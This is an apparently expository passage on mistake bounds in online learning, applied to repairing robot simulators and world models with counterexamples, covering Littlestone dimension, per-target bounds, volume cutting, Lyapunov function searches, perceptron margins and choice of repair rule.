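Lu (2023) points out in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* that plain bisection can fail here. No $c$ is consistent with a miss at 1/2 followed by catches at 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, because $c$ would have to be below 1/2 and at least as large as every number in that sequence, which converges to 1/2.

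A deterministic repair rule fixes the whole sequence of repairs in advance, so the catch distance can be set at the limit of that sequence from the start. Every such rule therefore has a catch distance at which the exploits never end. Lu notes that even if the test distances are uniformly random, no learner can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes for every catch distance, though a sensible learner's mistakes become rarer over time.

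*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that researchers usually read Littlestone's theorem as a negative result, because even classes as simple as this one have infinite dimension. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) calls classes of finite dimension "somewhat contrived" for the same reason. But the adversary's steps shrink quickly, and by the twentieth round they are about a trillionth of a metre, far smaller than an atom. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) traces the infinite dimension to the assumption that the adversary has infinite precision. Limiting that precision or tolerating small errors can restore a bound.

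### Three grades of answer

For a given model class, the best available guarantee has one of three grades:

- With a uniform bound, some repair rule never receives more than $m$ counterexamples, and the same $m$ holds for every target.
- With a per-target bound, some repair rule has a finite limit $m(h)$ for each target $h$, but no single number covers all targets.
- With no bound, every repair rule has at least one target for which no finite limit holds.

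The difference between the upper two grades lies in the order of the quantifiers. Let $M_A(h, x)$ be the number of mistakes that learner $A$ makes when the target is $h$ and the inputs arrive in the sequence $x$. A uniform bound requires

$$\exists A\;\exists m\;\forall h\;\forall x:\; M_A(h,x) \le m,$$

whereas a per-target bound requires only

$$\exists A\;\forall h\;\exists m\;\forall x:\; M_A(h,x) \le m.$$

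A uniform bound exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. To illustrate a per-target bound, suppose finitely many nails stick out of a floor, each at a single exact point, and any nail the robot drives over punctures a tyre. The builders don't know how many nails there are, so they submit a simulator that contains only the nails found so far. Each counterexample reveals a new nail, so a floor with $k$ nails causes at most $k$ punctures. No single bound works for every floor, because $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

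### Candidates on a list

Before Lu's work, the known per-target guarantees covered countable classes, whose members can be put in a list where each has a finite position. Every finite class is countable, and so is the set of all fractions, but the set of real numbers between 0 and 1 is not.

The simplest rule for a list is to submit the first candidate that agrees with all the reports. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, shows that this rule makes at most $m - 1$ errors if the target is in position $m$, because each error eliminates a candidate ahead of the target. If the target is the millionth candidate, finding it could therefore take 999,999 repairs.

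A weighted vote does far better. The builders give each candidate a positive prior weight, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict the answer whose surviving supporters have the largest total weight. The halving argument carries over, with weight in place of the number of candidates. The target's prior weight $p$ survives throughout, so after $M$ mistakes it is at most $2^{-M}$, and

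$$M \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

With equal weights on 1,024 candidates, this is the halving bound of 10. For an infinite list, Hutter suggests giving the candidate in position $i$ the weight $1/(i+1)^2$, which limits the number of mistakes to $2\log_2(i+1)$. If the millionth candidate is the correct one, at most 39 repairs are needed. The bound still grows without limit along the list, because infinitely many weights that sum to at most 1 must shrink towards zero.

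The same idea covers every simulator that can be written as a computer program. If each program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, in an encoding where no program is the beginning of another, then a target of $\ell$ bits leads to at most about $\ell$ mistakes. A 10-kilobyte target could therefore need up to about 80,000 repairs. No computer can carry out this vote exactly, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will never produce an answer.

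Builders with an explicit list of candidates don't have to vote over infinitely many of them. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) describes a learner that, after $n$ observations, checks only candidates 0 to $n$ and follows the earliest one that fits the observations. If the target is candidate $k$, the learner makes at most $k$ mistakes before the search reaches it. Each later mistake eliminates one of the $k$ candidates listed before the target, so the total is at most $2k$.

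### Exactly when a per-target bound exists

The floor with nails has a per-target bound, although its candidates don't fit on a list, since a nail can be at any of uncountably many points. Lu's 2023 theorem covers such cases. A class $H$ has a per-target bound if and only if it is a countable union of classes of finite Littlestone dimension:

$$H = H_1 \cup H_2 \cup H_3 \cup \dots, \qquad d_n = \mathrm{Ldim}(H_n) < \infty.$$

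For the nails, $H_n$ can be the class of floors with at most $n$ nails, which has dimension $n$.

To prove that such a union is enough, Lu gives an algorithm. It runs a copy $A_n$ of Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm for each $H_n$, and keeps a count $e_n$ of the mistakes that $A_n$ would have made so far. At each trial, it follows the copy with the smallest value of

$$e_n + n.$$

The term $e_n$ penalises copies that have been wrong, and $n$ penalises copies far down the list. Only finitely many copies need to be checked at any moment, because every copy with $n > e_1 + 1$ has a higher score than $A_1$.

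Suppose the target is in $H_k$. Then $A_k$ never makes more than $d_k$ mistakes, so its score never exceeds $D = d_k + k$. The algorithm therefore only follows copies whose score is at most $D$, and these are all among $A_1, \dots, A_D$. Each of them can mislead the algorithm at most $D$ times before its score passes $D$. The total number of mistakes is then at most

$$D^2 = (d_k + k)^2.$$

A closer count gives $D(D+1)/2$, because copy $A_n$ starts with a score of $n$ and can mislead the algorithm at most $D - n + 1$ times. The argument also works if the builders update the copies only after failures, as they would in a patching loop.

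For the converse, suppose some learner $A$ has a finite mistake bound $m(h)$ for every target $h$. Let $H_n$ be the set of targets with $m(h) = n$. Every target belongs to one of these classes, and $A$ makes at most $n$ mistakes on any target in $H_n$. Littlestone's lower bound then gives $\mathrm{Ldim}(H_n) \le n$, so $H$ is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension.

The bound depends on how the builders divide up the class. Suppose the gripper's margin is a whole number of grams with no upper limit, and the real margin is 1,000. If each margin is a separate class, the target is in position 1,001 with dimension 0, and the bound is about a million. If $H_n$ contains the margins below $2^n$, the target is in $H_{10}$, which has dimension 10, and the bound is $20^2 = 400$. Hutter's weighted vote has a bound of 19. The algorithm behind the first two bounds is mainly useful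 for showing that a bound exists, and a rule designed for the specific class can do much better.

Catch distances that can be any real number fail Lu's test. Any infinite set of thresholds has infinite dimension, so each part of finite dimension contains only finitely many catch distances. Countably many such parts therefore contain only countably many catch distances, which is too few to cover the real numbers.

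Lu proved that the condition is the same when the inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution and the limit $m(h)$ must hold with probability 1. This is because any finite sequence of inputs on which the learner does badly has a positive probability under some distribution. The condition also determines whether a learner can keep its regret low when the target is outside the class.

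### A target that only has to fit the answers so far

In the finite mistake trees, the adversary could choose the target last, because every path ends at a leaf and some candidate fits all the answers along the way. An infinite path has no leaf, so there may be no candidate that fits all its answers, even if some candidate fits the answers up to each point.

Suppose the builders assume that the catch distance is a fraction. The adversary above tests only fractions, and after any finite number of answers some fractions still fit. If the adversary's answers only have to fit some candidate after each round, it can therefore force a mistake in every round. But the tested distances may converge to an irrational number, which is not the catch distance of any candidate. If a single fraction must fit all the answers, the builders can list all fractions and take a weighted vote, which limits the number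 of mistakes by an amount that depends on the target fraction. For real catch distances, the two versions of the game have the same outcome because the limit is itself a candidate.

Kalociński and Steifer (2025) explain in *Computable universal online learning* that an adversary who can change targets does exactly as well as one who must fix a target from the closure of the class. The closure adds every function for which, given any finite set of inputs, some candidate matches it on that set. For example, the closure of the fractional catch distances includes the irrational ones, and the closure of the floors with finitely many nails includes floors with infinitely many.

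A real gripper's catch distance doesn't change with the answers, so the target is fixed. But that distance need not be a fraction, and the builders can't tell from any finite log whether it is. The per-target bound fails if the distance is irrational, so it is worth very little as a guarantee about a physical quantity.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that a learner can always limit its mistakes against the mind-changing adversary to a finite number if and only if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. If the class has such a tree, the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

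Having an infinitely deep mistake tree is a stronger condition than having infinite dimension. If the margin can be any whole number, there are mistake trees of every finite depth, so the dimension is infinite. But once the adversary puts a load of $x$ grams at the root, the answer "drops" leaves only the $x$ margins below $x$, so that side of the tree has to end and no single tree can be infinitely deep.

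The proof uses a game in which one player names inputs and the other answers them. The answering player wins as soon as no candidate fits all the answers. Because any such win comes after finitely many moves, a theorem of Gale and Stewart implies that one of the players has a winning strategy. If it is the player who names inputs, the strategy is an infinite Littlestone tree. Otherwise, the builders can use the answering player's strategy by always predicting the opposite of its answer. Whenever they are wrong, the true answer matches the strategy's, so the game advances by one move. If the mistakes never ended, the answering player would win and no candidate would fit, which contradicts the rule that some candidate always fits.

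Neither this condition nor Lu's implies the other. The fractions and the nails have per-target bounds, although both classes have infinite trees. Bousquet and colleagues give a class with neither an infinite tree nor per-target bounds. In the floor version of their example, there is exactly one nail, and each input is a route that touches finitely many points. The builders predict "no puncture" for every route until the first puncture. If that route has $s$ points, the nail has $s$ possible positions, and halving then needs at most $\log_2 s$ more mistakes. Every run therefore has finitely many mistakes. But there is no bound on their number, even for a fixed nail, because the adversary can make the first punctured route as long as it likes.

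| Unknown | Uniform bound | Per-target bound | Infinite tree | Endless mistakes with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin from 0 to 1,023 grams | 10 | yes | no | impossible |
| Whole-number margin, no upper limit | no | yes | no | impossible |
| Finitely many nails | no | yes | yes | impossible |
| Fractional catch distance | no | yes | yes | impossible |
| One nail, routes of any finite length | no | no | no | impossible |
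| Real catch distance | no | no | yes | possible |

Lu's 2023 paper left open which classes can be learned with only finitely many mistakes on every run against a fixed target. In 2026, Lu answered this with a condition on finite records of observations. The condition requires a ranking of the records in which no target allows an infinite descent. The lowest-ranked part of each record serves as its evidence, and two contradictory records must never have the same evidence. A learner can then predict from the evidence alone, and every mistake moves it to evidence of lower rank.

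If the set of possible inputs is countable, this condition holds exactly when the class is countable, and a per-target bound then exists as well. The case of the single nail cannot arise with such inputs. Any simulator whose inputs are digital records has a countable input set, since computers, as Kalociński and Steifer observe, work with countable domains. Real catch distances remain a problem even when the test distances are all fractions, because there are still uncountably many possible catch distances.

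### Knowing that the last exploit is behind you

Suppose a repair rule guarantees at most ten counterexamples for every target. Once the builders have made the repair for the tenth, the next model has no errors, since any remaining error could serve as an eleventh counterexample. The builders can therefore use a uniform bound to certify that they have found the last exploit, but only if they know the bound, which may be too hard to compute for an irregular class.

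If the planner stops producing counterexamples after three, a limit of ten does not rule out more. The builders can tighten the limit by computing the dimension of the remaining candidates after each repair, because that dimension limits the number of counterexamples still to come. In the gripper example with a real margin of 5 grams, the first counterexample lowered the dimension from 3 to 1.

A per-target bound alone gives no certificate, because the limit $m(h)$ depends on the unknown target. After ten punctures, a floor with ten nails and a floor with eleven both fit the record. The builders know that the punctures will stop, but they can never be sure that the last one has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes this situation with William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

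Sometimes a counterexample turns a per-target bound into a uniform one partway through. If the margin has no upper limit, the builders can start by submitting a simulator in which the gripper holds any load. Suppose the gripper then drops a load a million grams above its rated weight. Only a million margins remain possible, so the builders can guarantee at most 19 further counterexamples. Bousquet and colleagues extend the Littlestone dimension to infinite ordinal numbers to record how many mistakes the builders may have to make before they have such a bound. At the smallest infinite value, $\omega$, they have it after the first mistake. At $\omega + 1$ it can take two mistakes, and at $\omega + \omega$ the builders learn from the first mistake only how many more they may have to make before they have a bound. With the nails or the fractional catch distances, they may never have one.

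Logicians similarly distinguish converging on the truth from knowing that one has reached it. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) calls the latter conclusive learning. A learner can identify the actual world with a single, final guess if and only if every possible world has a finite set of observations that fits no other. For example, seeing the gripper hold 5 grams and drop 6 identifies a margin of 5 grams. No finite set of tests can single out one real-valued catch distance or prove that a floor has no more nails.

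If the builders are willing to treat their weights as prior probabilities, they can at least bound the chance of more than a given number of mistakes. They do this by adding up the probabilities of all the candidates whose bound exceeds that number. With weights of $1/(i+1)^2$, scaled to add up to 1, the probability of more than 20 mistakes is at most about 0.15%, though this figure is only as reliable as the weights.

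### Few mistakes or an early last mistake

Even a uniform bound on mistakes doesn't determine when the last one will come, and trying to make it come sooner can increase the total. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves this for a different learning problem, in which a generator outputs a new string at each step and then sees a valid string from an unknown target language. An output outside the target language is a mistake, but the generator isn't told when it makes one. Builders who patch a simulator do find out about its mistakes, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to their case.

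A generator can make few mistakes and still make its last one late. Suppose two possible languages have exactly $n$ strings in common. A careful generator outputs shared strings for as long as it can and then has to guess, so it makes at most one mistake, but possibly as late as step $n + 1$. For any finite set of $k$ languages, Kleinberg and colleagues found an algorithm that gives the best possible guarantee on how early the last mistake occurs and makes at most $\log_2 k$ mistakes.

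For infinite lists, making few mistakes can conflict with making the last one early. One algorithm makes at most $3\log_2 i + 0.72$ mistakes when the target is the language in position $i$, or 30 for position 1,000. Other algorithms guarantee that the last mistake comes by a deadline, which depends on $i$ and on how many strings the target shares with languages earlier on the list. Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a list on which every algorithm with such a deadline makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $i$, or roughly 1,000 mistakes for position 1,000.

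On that list, each language shares a long but finite run of strings with all the later ones, and the runs grow rapidly. The adversary presents one run after another. When a run ends, the generator can output a string that belongs only to the current language, which is a mistake if the target comes later on the list. If it outputs anything else, the adversary can make the current language the target, and the mistake then comes after the deadline. A generator that meets every deadline must therefore output a string that belongs only to the current language at the end of each run, and it makes another mistake each time until it reaches the target.

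## Getting a bound back with finite precision, tolerance or margin

When the gripper's catch distance is a real number, the exploits can go on forever because an adversary can always test closer to the true cut-off. The number of exploits is bounded again if tests cannot come arbitrarily close to the cut-off, or if the closest ones do not count. The builders can use finite precision, so the simulator distinguishes only finitely many distances. They can set a tolerance and ignore smaller errors. Or they can assume a margin, meaning no test falls within a certain distance of the cut-off.

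Designers choose the tolerance, but the margin is an assumption about the world. Finite precision involves both a choice and an assumption, because designers choose how many bits to store and then assume that some value they can store matches the real system, which may not be true.

### Counting the bits

A simulator with $k$ adjustable parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{kb}$ settings. If the builders repair it by majority vote, the halving bound gives at most

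$$\log_2 2^{kb} = kb$$

counterexamples. Suppose they know everything about a robot arm except the friction in its joint, the mass of its load and the delay of its motor. With 16 bits for each number, the limit is 48. With 32 bits it is 96, although this squares the number of candidates.

Every model in a computer has finitely many settings, so it may seem that every model is safe to patch. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a world model with 1.4 billion parameters for a humanoid robot that has to lift a box by its handle. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the limit is

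$$1.4 \times 10^9 \times 16 = 22.4 \text{ billion}$$

counterexamples. Amigo's team did patch exploits in this model. They trained policies that earned artificially high rewards from its errors, ran those policies on the real robot, and finetuned the model on the resulting data. Seven rounds of targeted data collection produced 4.4 hours of data, or about 38 minutes per round. At one counterexample per round, 22.4 billion of them would take 1.6 million years of robot time. A single round can reveal many errors, but even at one per second the robot would need about 710 years.

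The figure also assumes a majority vote among all settings that fit the reports. Nobody can carry out that vote with $2^{22.4\text{ billion}}$ candidates, and finetuning is not such a vote. For a rule that submits any setting consistent with the reports, the general limit is the number of settings minus one, which has about 6.7 billion digits. The true Littlestone dimension may be far below 22.4 billion because many settings make the same predictions, but computing it is impractical for a network this large. The objection is therefore mathematically correct, but the resulting limit is useful only for simulators with a modest number of parameters.

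Rounding the parameters can also leave the target outside the class if the inputs are not coarse as well. Suppose the simulator stores catch distances in whole millimetres and the real distance is 300.4 mm. The setting 300 wrongly predicts a miss at 300.2 mm, and the setting 301 wrongly predicts a catch at 300.7 mm, so no setting is correct. If all boxes stand at whole-millimetre distances, the setting 300 makes the right prediction for every box.

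Rounding the inputs in the log is not enough. The gripper catches a box at 300.2 mm and misses one at 300.45 mm, but the log records both distances as 300 mm. The two reports contradict each other, so together they eliminate every candidate.

### An interval at finite resolution

Suppose the gripper holds an object only if its width lies in a certain band. Narrower objects slip through, and wider ones don't fit. If the sensor distinguishes $m$ widths, each candidate is an interval of these widths, or the empty set for a gripper that holds nothing. Earlier work had established only how fast the Littlestone dimension of this class grows, and Daga and Ramu determined it exactly. For $m \ge 3$ it is the larger of

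$$2\left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{4(m+1)}{7} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad 2\left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{2(m+1)}{5} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

This is always about 1.6 to 2.7 less than $2\log_2(m+1)$. For larger $m$, doubling $m+1$ adds exactly two mistakes, one for each end of the interval.

| Widths the sensor distinguishes | Bits per endpoint | Limit from counting bits | Exact dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
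| 255 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| 4,095 | 12 | 24 | 22 |
| 65,535 | 16 | 32 | 30 |

Counting bits gives an almost exact bound here. Each extra bit of sensor resolution allows two more exploits, so with unlimited resolution the number of exploits is unlimited. If the gripper holds objects in up to $j$ separate bands, doubling the resolution eventually adds $2j$ mistakes.

Until the gripper first holds an object, the natural repair rule predicts that it will hold nothing. After that, the rule runs a binary search for each end of the band. With 4,095 widths, an adversary can force this rule into 23 mistakes, one more than it can force on an optimal learner. Daga and Ramu found that the rule makes one extra mistake for about half of all sizes below 100,000, and never more than one. An optimal learner must therefore sometimes predict a hold before it has seen one. But on randomly ordered widths, the natural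 rule made fewer mistakes on average than their optimal learner.

In a patching loop, the natural rule may never get past its first step, because a planner won't pick anything up while the simulator predicts that the gripper holds nothing.

### Ignoring errors below a tolerance

Now let the catch distance be any real number between 0 and 1 metre again, and let the builders always submit the midpoint of the remaining range. Every counterexample lies between the submitted distance and the real one, so it eliminates at least half of the range. After $M$ counterexamples the range is at most $2^{-M}$ metres long. To shrink it to a length of $\varepsilon$, the builders need at most

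$$\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$$

counterexamples, which is 10 for a millimetre and 20 for a micrometre. An adversary can continue to refute every model, but from then on only with boxes less than a millimetre from the true cut-off. The builders have decided not to count those errors.

The robot still misses those boxes, however. The builders can limit these misses by adding a safety distance, so that the planner attempts a catch only if the gripper closes at least 1 mm nearer than the simulator requires. A miss then shows that the simulator overestimates the catch distance by more than 1 mm. After nine misses, the remaining range is less than 2 mm long, so its midpoint is less than 1 mm from the truth and the robot never misses again. The safety distance shortens the robot's reach by 1 mm. This works for a single catch, but in a long plan, many errors below the tolerance can add up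 to a large one.

### Cutting away volume

With several unknown parameters, the remaining candidates fill a region instead of a range. Suppose the simulator describes each task by $n$ known numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and predicts success when

$$\theta \cdot x = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n \ge \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is known, but the weights $\theta$ are not. Let $\hat\theta$ be the submitted weights and $\theta^*$ the true ones. If the simulator predicts success and the robot fails, then

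$$\theta^* \cdot x < \tau \le \hat\theta \cdot x.$$

The true weights therefore lie on one side of a hyperplane through $\hat\theta$, so the builders can discard the other side. If the simulator wrongly predicts failure, the same argument works with the sides swapped.

A cut near the edge of the region may remove almost nothing, so the builders should submit a point in the middle, such as the centre of gravity. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016) uses this theorem to search for several unknown parameters at once. With one parameter, the centre of gravity is the midpoint and each cut removes half.

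To get a limit from this, the builders again need a tolerance. Suppose they ignore any counterexample whose correct answer would change if the true weights moved by a distance of $r$ or less. All the other reports agree with every setting within $r$ of $\theta^*$, so a ball of radius $r$ around $\theta^*$ is never cut. If the search starts from a ball of radius $R$ that contains this small ball, the volumes after $M$ counterexamples satisfy

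$$r^n \le \left(1 - \frac1e\right)^M R^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{n \ln(R/r)}{-\ln(1 - 1/e)} \approx 2.18\, n \ln\frac{R}{r}.$$

For $n = 10$ and $R/r = 1{,}000$, the large ball has $10^{30}$ times the volume of the small one, and the builders need at most 150 cuts. Making the tolerance a thousand times finer adds about 150 more. A majority vote weighted by volume would halve the region with each counterexample and need only about 100, but its predictions may not match any single setting of the weights.

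Most of the computation goes into finding the centre. *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) notes that the exact centre is easy to compute for up to three parameters but hard to compute in general. A random walk can find an approximate centre, and cuts through it still remove a constant fraction of the volume with high probability. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) calls the exact method impractical and gives the ellipsoid method as a more practical alternative.

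The proof also requires the prediction to depend on the parameters in a simple way. In a neural network, a counterexample usually does not make a flat cut through the space of weights, and the remaining weights need not form a convex region, so Grünbaum's theorem does not apply.

### Making a search for Lyapunov functions stop

Control engineers have used volume cutting to guarantee that a search driven by counterexamples ends. They are looking for a proof that a system is stable, in the form of a Lyapunov function. Such a function assigns a number to every state of the system. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, compare it to a generalised energy: a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. If the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)$ and the system should come to rest at 0,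 a Lyapunov function $V$ satisfies

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \quad\text{for all other states } x.$$

The last condition means $V$ decreases along every path of the system. When a controller steers the system, engineers look for a control Lyapunov function, which means that in every state, at least one available control input makes $V$ decrease.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, search among weighted sums of $r$ fixed functions, such as products of two state variables. Their loop has three parts:

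1. A learner submits a set of coefficients.
2. A verifier looks for a state where the resulting function violates one of the conditions. If there is none, the search has succeeded.
3. A demonstrator, which is an existing but slow controller, supplies a control input for that state. The next candidate must be positive there and decrease under this input.

Both requirements are linear in the coefficients, so each one cuts the region along a hyperplane. The submitted candidate violates at least one of them, so the cuts remove it from the region. Unlike a learner of world models, this learner does not have to find one particular target, because many functions may pass the test.

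Instead of the centre of gravity, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan submit the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Each cut shrinks the volume of this ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of its previous value. The coefficients start between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and the search gives up once the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius $\delta$. It therefore stops after at most

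$$\frac{r \ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\ln(9/8)}$$

iterations. With their values of $\Delta = 100$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to about 98 iterations per coefficient. The table compares this limit with successful runs. Its last column shows how many iterations the search took when they submitted the centre of the largest ball instead.

| System | Coefficients | Guaranteed limit (rounded) | Iterations, ellipsoid centre | Iterations, ball centre |
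|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle robot | 10 | 980 | 25 | 99 |
| Ducted fan in forward flight | 10 | 980 | 64 | 676 |
| Cart on a spring with a rotating arm | 10 | 980 | 76 | 185 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 21 | 2,050 | 116 | 499 |
| Two bicycle robots | 36 | 3,520 | 81 | 759 |

Searches using the ellipsoid centre needed less than a tenth of the proven maximum number of iterations. The centre of the largest ball is easier to compute, but it comes with no guarantee about how much volume each cut removes, and searches using it took between two and eleven times as many iterations.

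For the two bicycles, the search also took fewer iterations, 66 instead of 81, when the verifier returned the state with the largest violation as the counterexample. But finding those states was so slow that the total time rose from 46 to 133 minutes.

The verifier needs equations for the system, which Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan approximated with polynomials, so the proof of stability applies to the equations and not directly to the machine. Their method does not handle noisy demonstrations. A faulty demonstrator can make the search fail, but it cannot make the verifier accept a wrong function. If the search ends without a result, this shows only that no weighted sum of the chosen functions fits the demonstrator with room to change the coefficients by $\delta$. A valid function may still exist outside that family or without that much room.

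A search guided by counterexamples may never stop without a suitable rule for choosing candidates. Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) found that their first algorithm in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* could run forever, so they added cutting planes to make it terminate.

Hsieh and colleagues extended the approach to systems without known equations, where engineers can only choose a state and measure how it changes. The method needs a Lipschitz bound instead of equations, which limits how much the rate of change can differ between nearby states. Each successful search tried at most seven candidates, but one needed 116,843 measurements to check them. For a pendulum with a neural-network controller, the Lipschitz bound was so large that the search stopped without a proof, even though its last candidate was valid. A limit on rejected candidates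 therefore does not limit the number of tests needed to accept one.

### Assuming that no test comes close

Sometimes the cases that occur in practice all lie well away from the cut-off. If a gripper fails at 3.5 kg and every box in the warehouse weighs either less than 2 kg or more than 5 kg, no box comes within 1.5 kg of the limit. The simulator therefore only needs to locate the limit to within 1.5 kg.

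The classic bound of this kind belongs to the perceptron, a learning rule that Rosenblatt published in 1958. It describes each object by a vector of features $x$ of length at most $R$, and labels it $y = 1$ if the gripper holds it and $y = -1$ if not. The assumption is that some vector $v$ of length 1 satisfies

$$y\,(v \cdot x) \ge \gamma > 0$$

for every object that the robot encounters. The number $\gamma$ is the margin. The learner starts with the weights $w = 0$ and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. After a mistake, it replaces $w$ with $w + yx$.

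Novikoff proved in 1962 that this rule makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, and Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short version of the proof. It compares two ways of measuring $w$ after $M$ mistakes:

- Each mistake adds $y(v \cdot x) \ge \gamma$ to $v \cdot w$, so $v \cdot w \ge M\gamma$.
- Each mistake changes the squared length of $w$ to $\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2$. The middle term is at most 0, because the prediction was wrong, and the last is at most $R^2$. Hence $\|w\|^2 \le MR^2$.

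Since $v$ has length 1, $v \cdot w$ cannot exceed the length of $w$. Therefore

$$M\gamma \le v \cdot w \le \|w\| \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

With $R = 1$, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 100 mistakes, and a margin of 0.01 allows at most 10,000. The number of features does not appear in the bound, and each repair is a single vector addition.

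Volume cutting can use the same margin. Any weight vector within $\gamma/R$ of $v$ also classifies every object correctly, because such a small change in $v$ changes $v \cdot x$ by less than $\gamma$. These vectors form a ball that no report can cut, like the ball the tolerance gave earlier. With 10 features, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the limit for volume cutting is about 100 counterexamples, compared with 10,000 for the perceptron. But the volume-cutting limit grows with the number of features, so the perceptron has the better guarantee above roughly 1,000 features.

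A planner tends to violate the margin assumption because it tests the edge of what the simulator allows. As the simulator improves, that edge moves closer to the real cut-off. The assumption is safer when the planner can choose only from a fixed stock of objects, like the boxes in the warehouse.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh also show what happens when some objects fall inside the margin. The bound becomes

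$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ adds up $\max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y(v \cdot x)/\gamma\bigr)$ over all mistakes. A mistake on an object exactly at the border adds 1 to $L$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 25 such mistakes, the bound rises from 100 to 225. It is no longer a limit that the builders know in advance, because every new border case can raise it.

### Margins in neural networks

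*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) proves similar bounds for networks whose neurons output only a sign. Without a margin, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes even on a network with one input and one output neuron, because this network is a threshold.

Suppose instead that every input vector has length at most 1 and stays at least $\gamma$ away from the border of every neuron in the first layer. The number of mistakes is then bounded, but for small $\gamma$ it can grow exponentially with the input dimension $d$. The first layer's borders divide the input space into cells, and the later layers can give each cell its own label, so the learner may have to make a mistake in one cell after another. For some networks, no learner can avoid this growth. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $d = 100$, the upper bound is around $10^{120}$.

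Daniely and colleagues obtain smaller bounds from further assumptions. If the output depends on only $k$ unknown directions in the input space, the bound is roughly

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{\gamma}\right)^{k+2}.$$

With $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this is about 50,000, however many inputs the network has. Alternatively, one can assume a margin at every neuron in every layer. For a network with $L$ layers and $Y$ possible outputs, the bound is then about

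$$\frac{\log Y}{\gamma^{4L+2}}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or neurons, but whether it must grow exponentially with depth is an open question. Both estimates omit constant and logarithmic factors, and they apply to the algorithms in the proofs, not to ordinary finetuning. Those algorithms must be given the margin in advance, and a version that doesn't need it raises the bound to as much as its fourth power.

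Even with a margin of 0.1 at every neuron, the bound for three layers and two possible outputs is already about $10^{14}$. That is thousands of times larger than the bound of 22.4 billion from counting the bits in the humanoid's world model.

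## Choosing the repair rule: refitting, voting and staying inside the model class

The repair rules with the best bounds are the hardest to run. After a counterexample, a team can refit the model, meaning it submits any candidate that agrees with all the reports so far. It can instead submit the majority vote of the remaining candidates, or run Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm.

The choice of repair rule can matter a great deal even for a very simple class. Suppose a robot has to open a door by typing a four-digit code into a keypad, and exactly one of the 10,000 codes works. In each candidate simulator, exactly one code opens the door, so the candidates are singletons, like the floors with one weak tile, and their Littlestone dimension is 1.

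| Repair rule | Work required | General limit on counterexamples | Limit for the keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | find one candidate that fits the reports | $\lvert H\rvert - 1$ | 9,999 |
| Majority vote | poll all surviving candidates for each prediction | $\log_2 \lvert H\rvert$ | 1 |
| Standard optimal algorithm | compare two Littlestone dimensions for each prediction | $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ | 1 |

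If the class comes as a complete table, refitting takes at most one pass through it. Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, point out that halving needs time proportional to the number of candidates for each prediction, and that the standard optimal algorithm relies on the Littlestone dimension, which is hard to compute. The gap between refitting and the standard optimal algorithm can be even wider for infinite classes. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* considers classes whose candidates a program can list one after another. The program can always refit by going through the list until it reaches a candidate that fits. But Hasrati and Ben-David found classes of this kind, with finite Littlestone dimension, for which no program can run the standard optimal algorithm.

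### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner submits only candidates from the model class, while an improper learner may submit any function. Refitting is proper. The majority vote and the standard optimal algorithm are usually improper, which is why they do so well on the keypad.

A proper learner has to name a code. If it names 0000, the adversary reports that 0000 doesn't open the door. This is consistent with every other candidate, so the report eliminates only 0000. Whatever order the learner names the codes in, the adversary can repeat this until one code is left, which takes 9,999 counterexamples, or $n - 1$ for $n$ codes.

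An improper learner can submit the simulator in which no code works. The first counterexample then reveals the target, as in the example of the floor with one weak tile.

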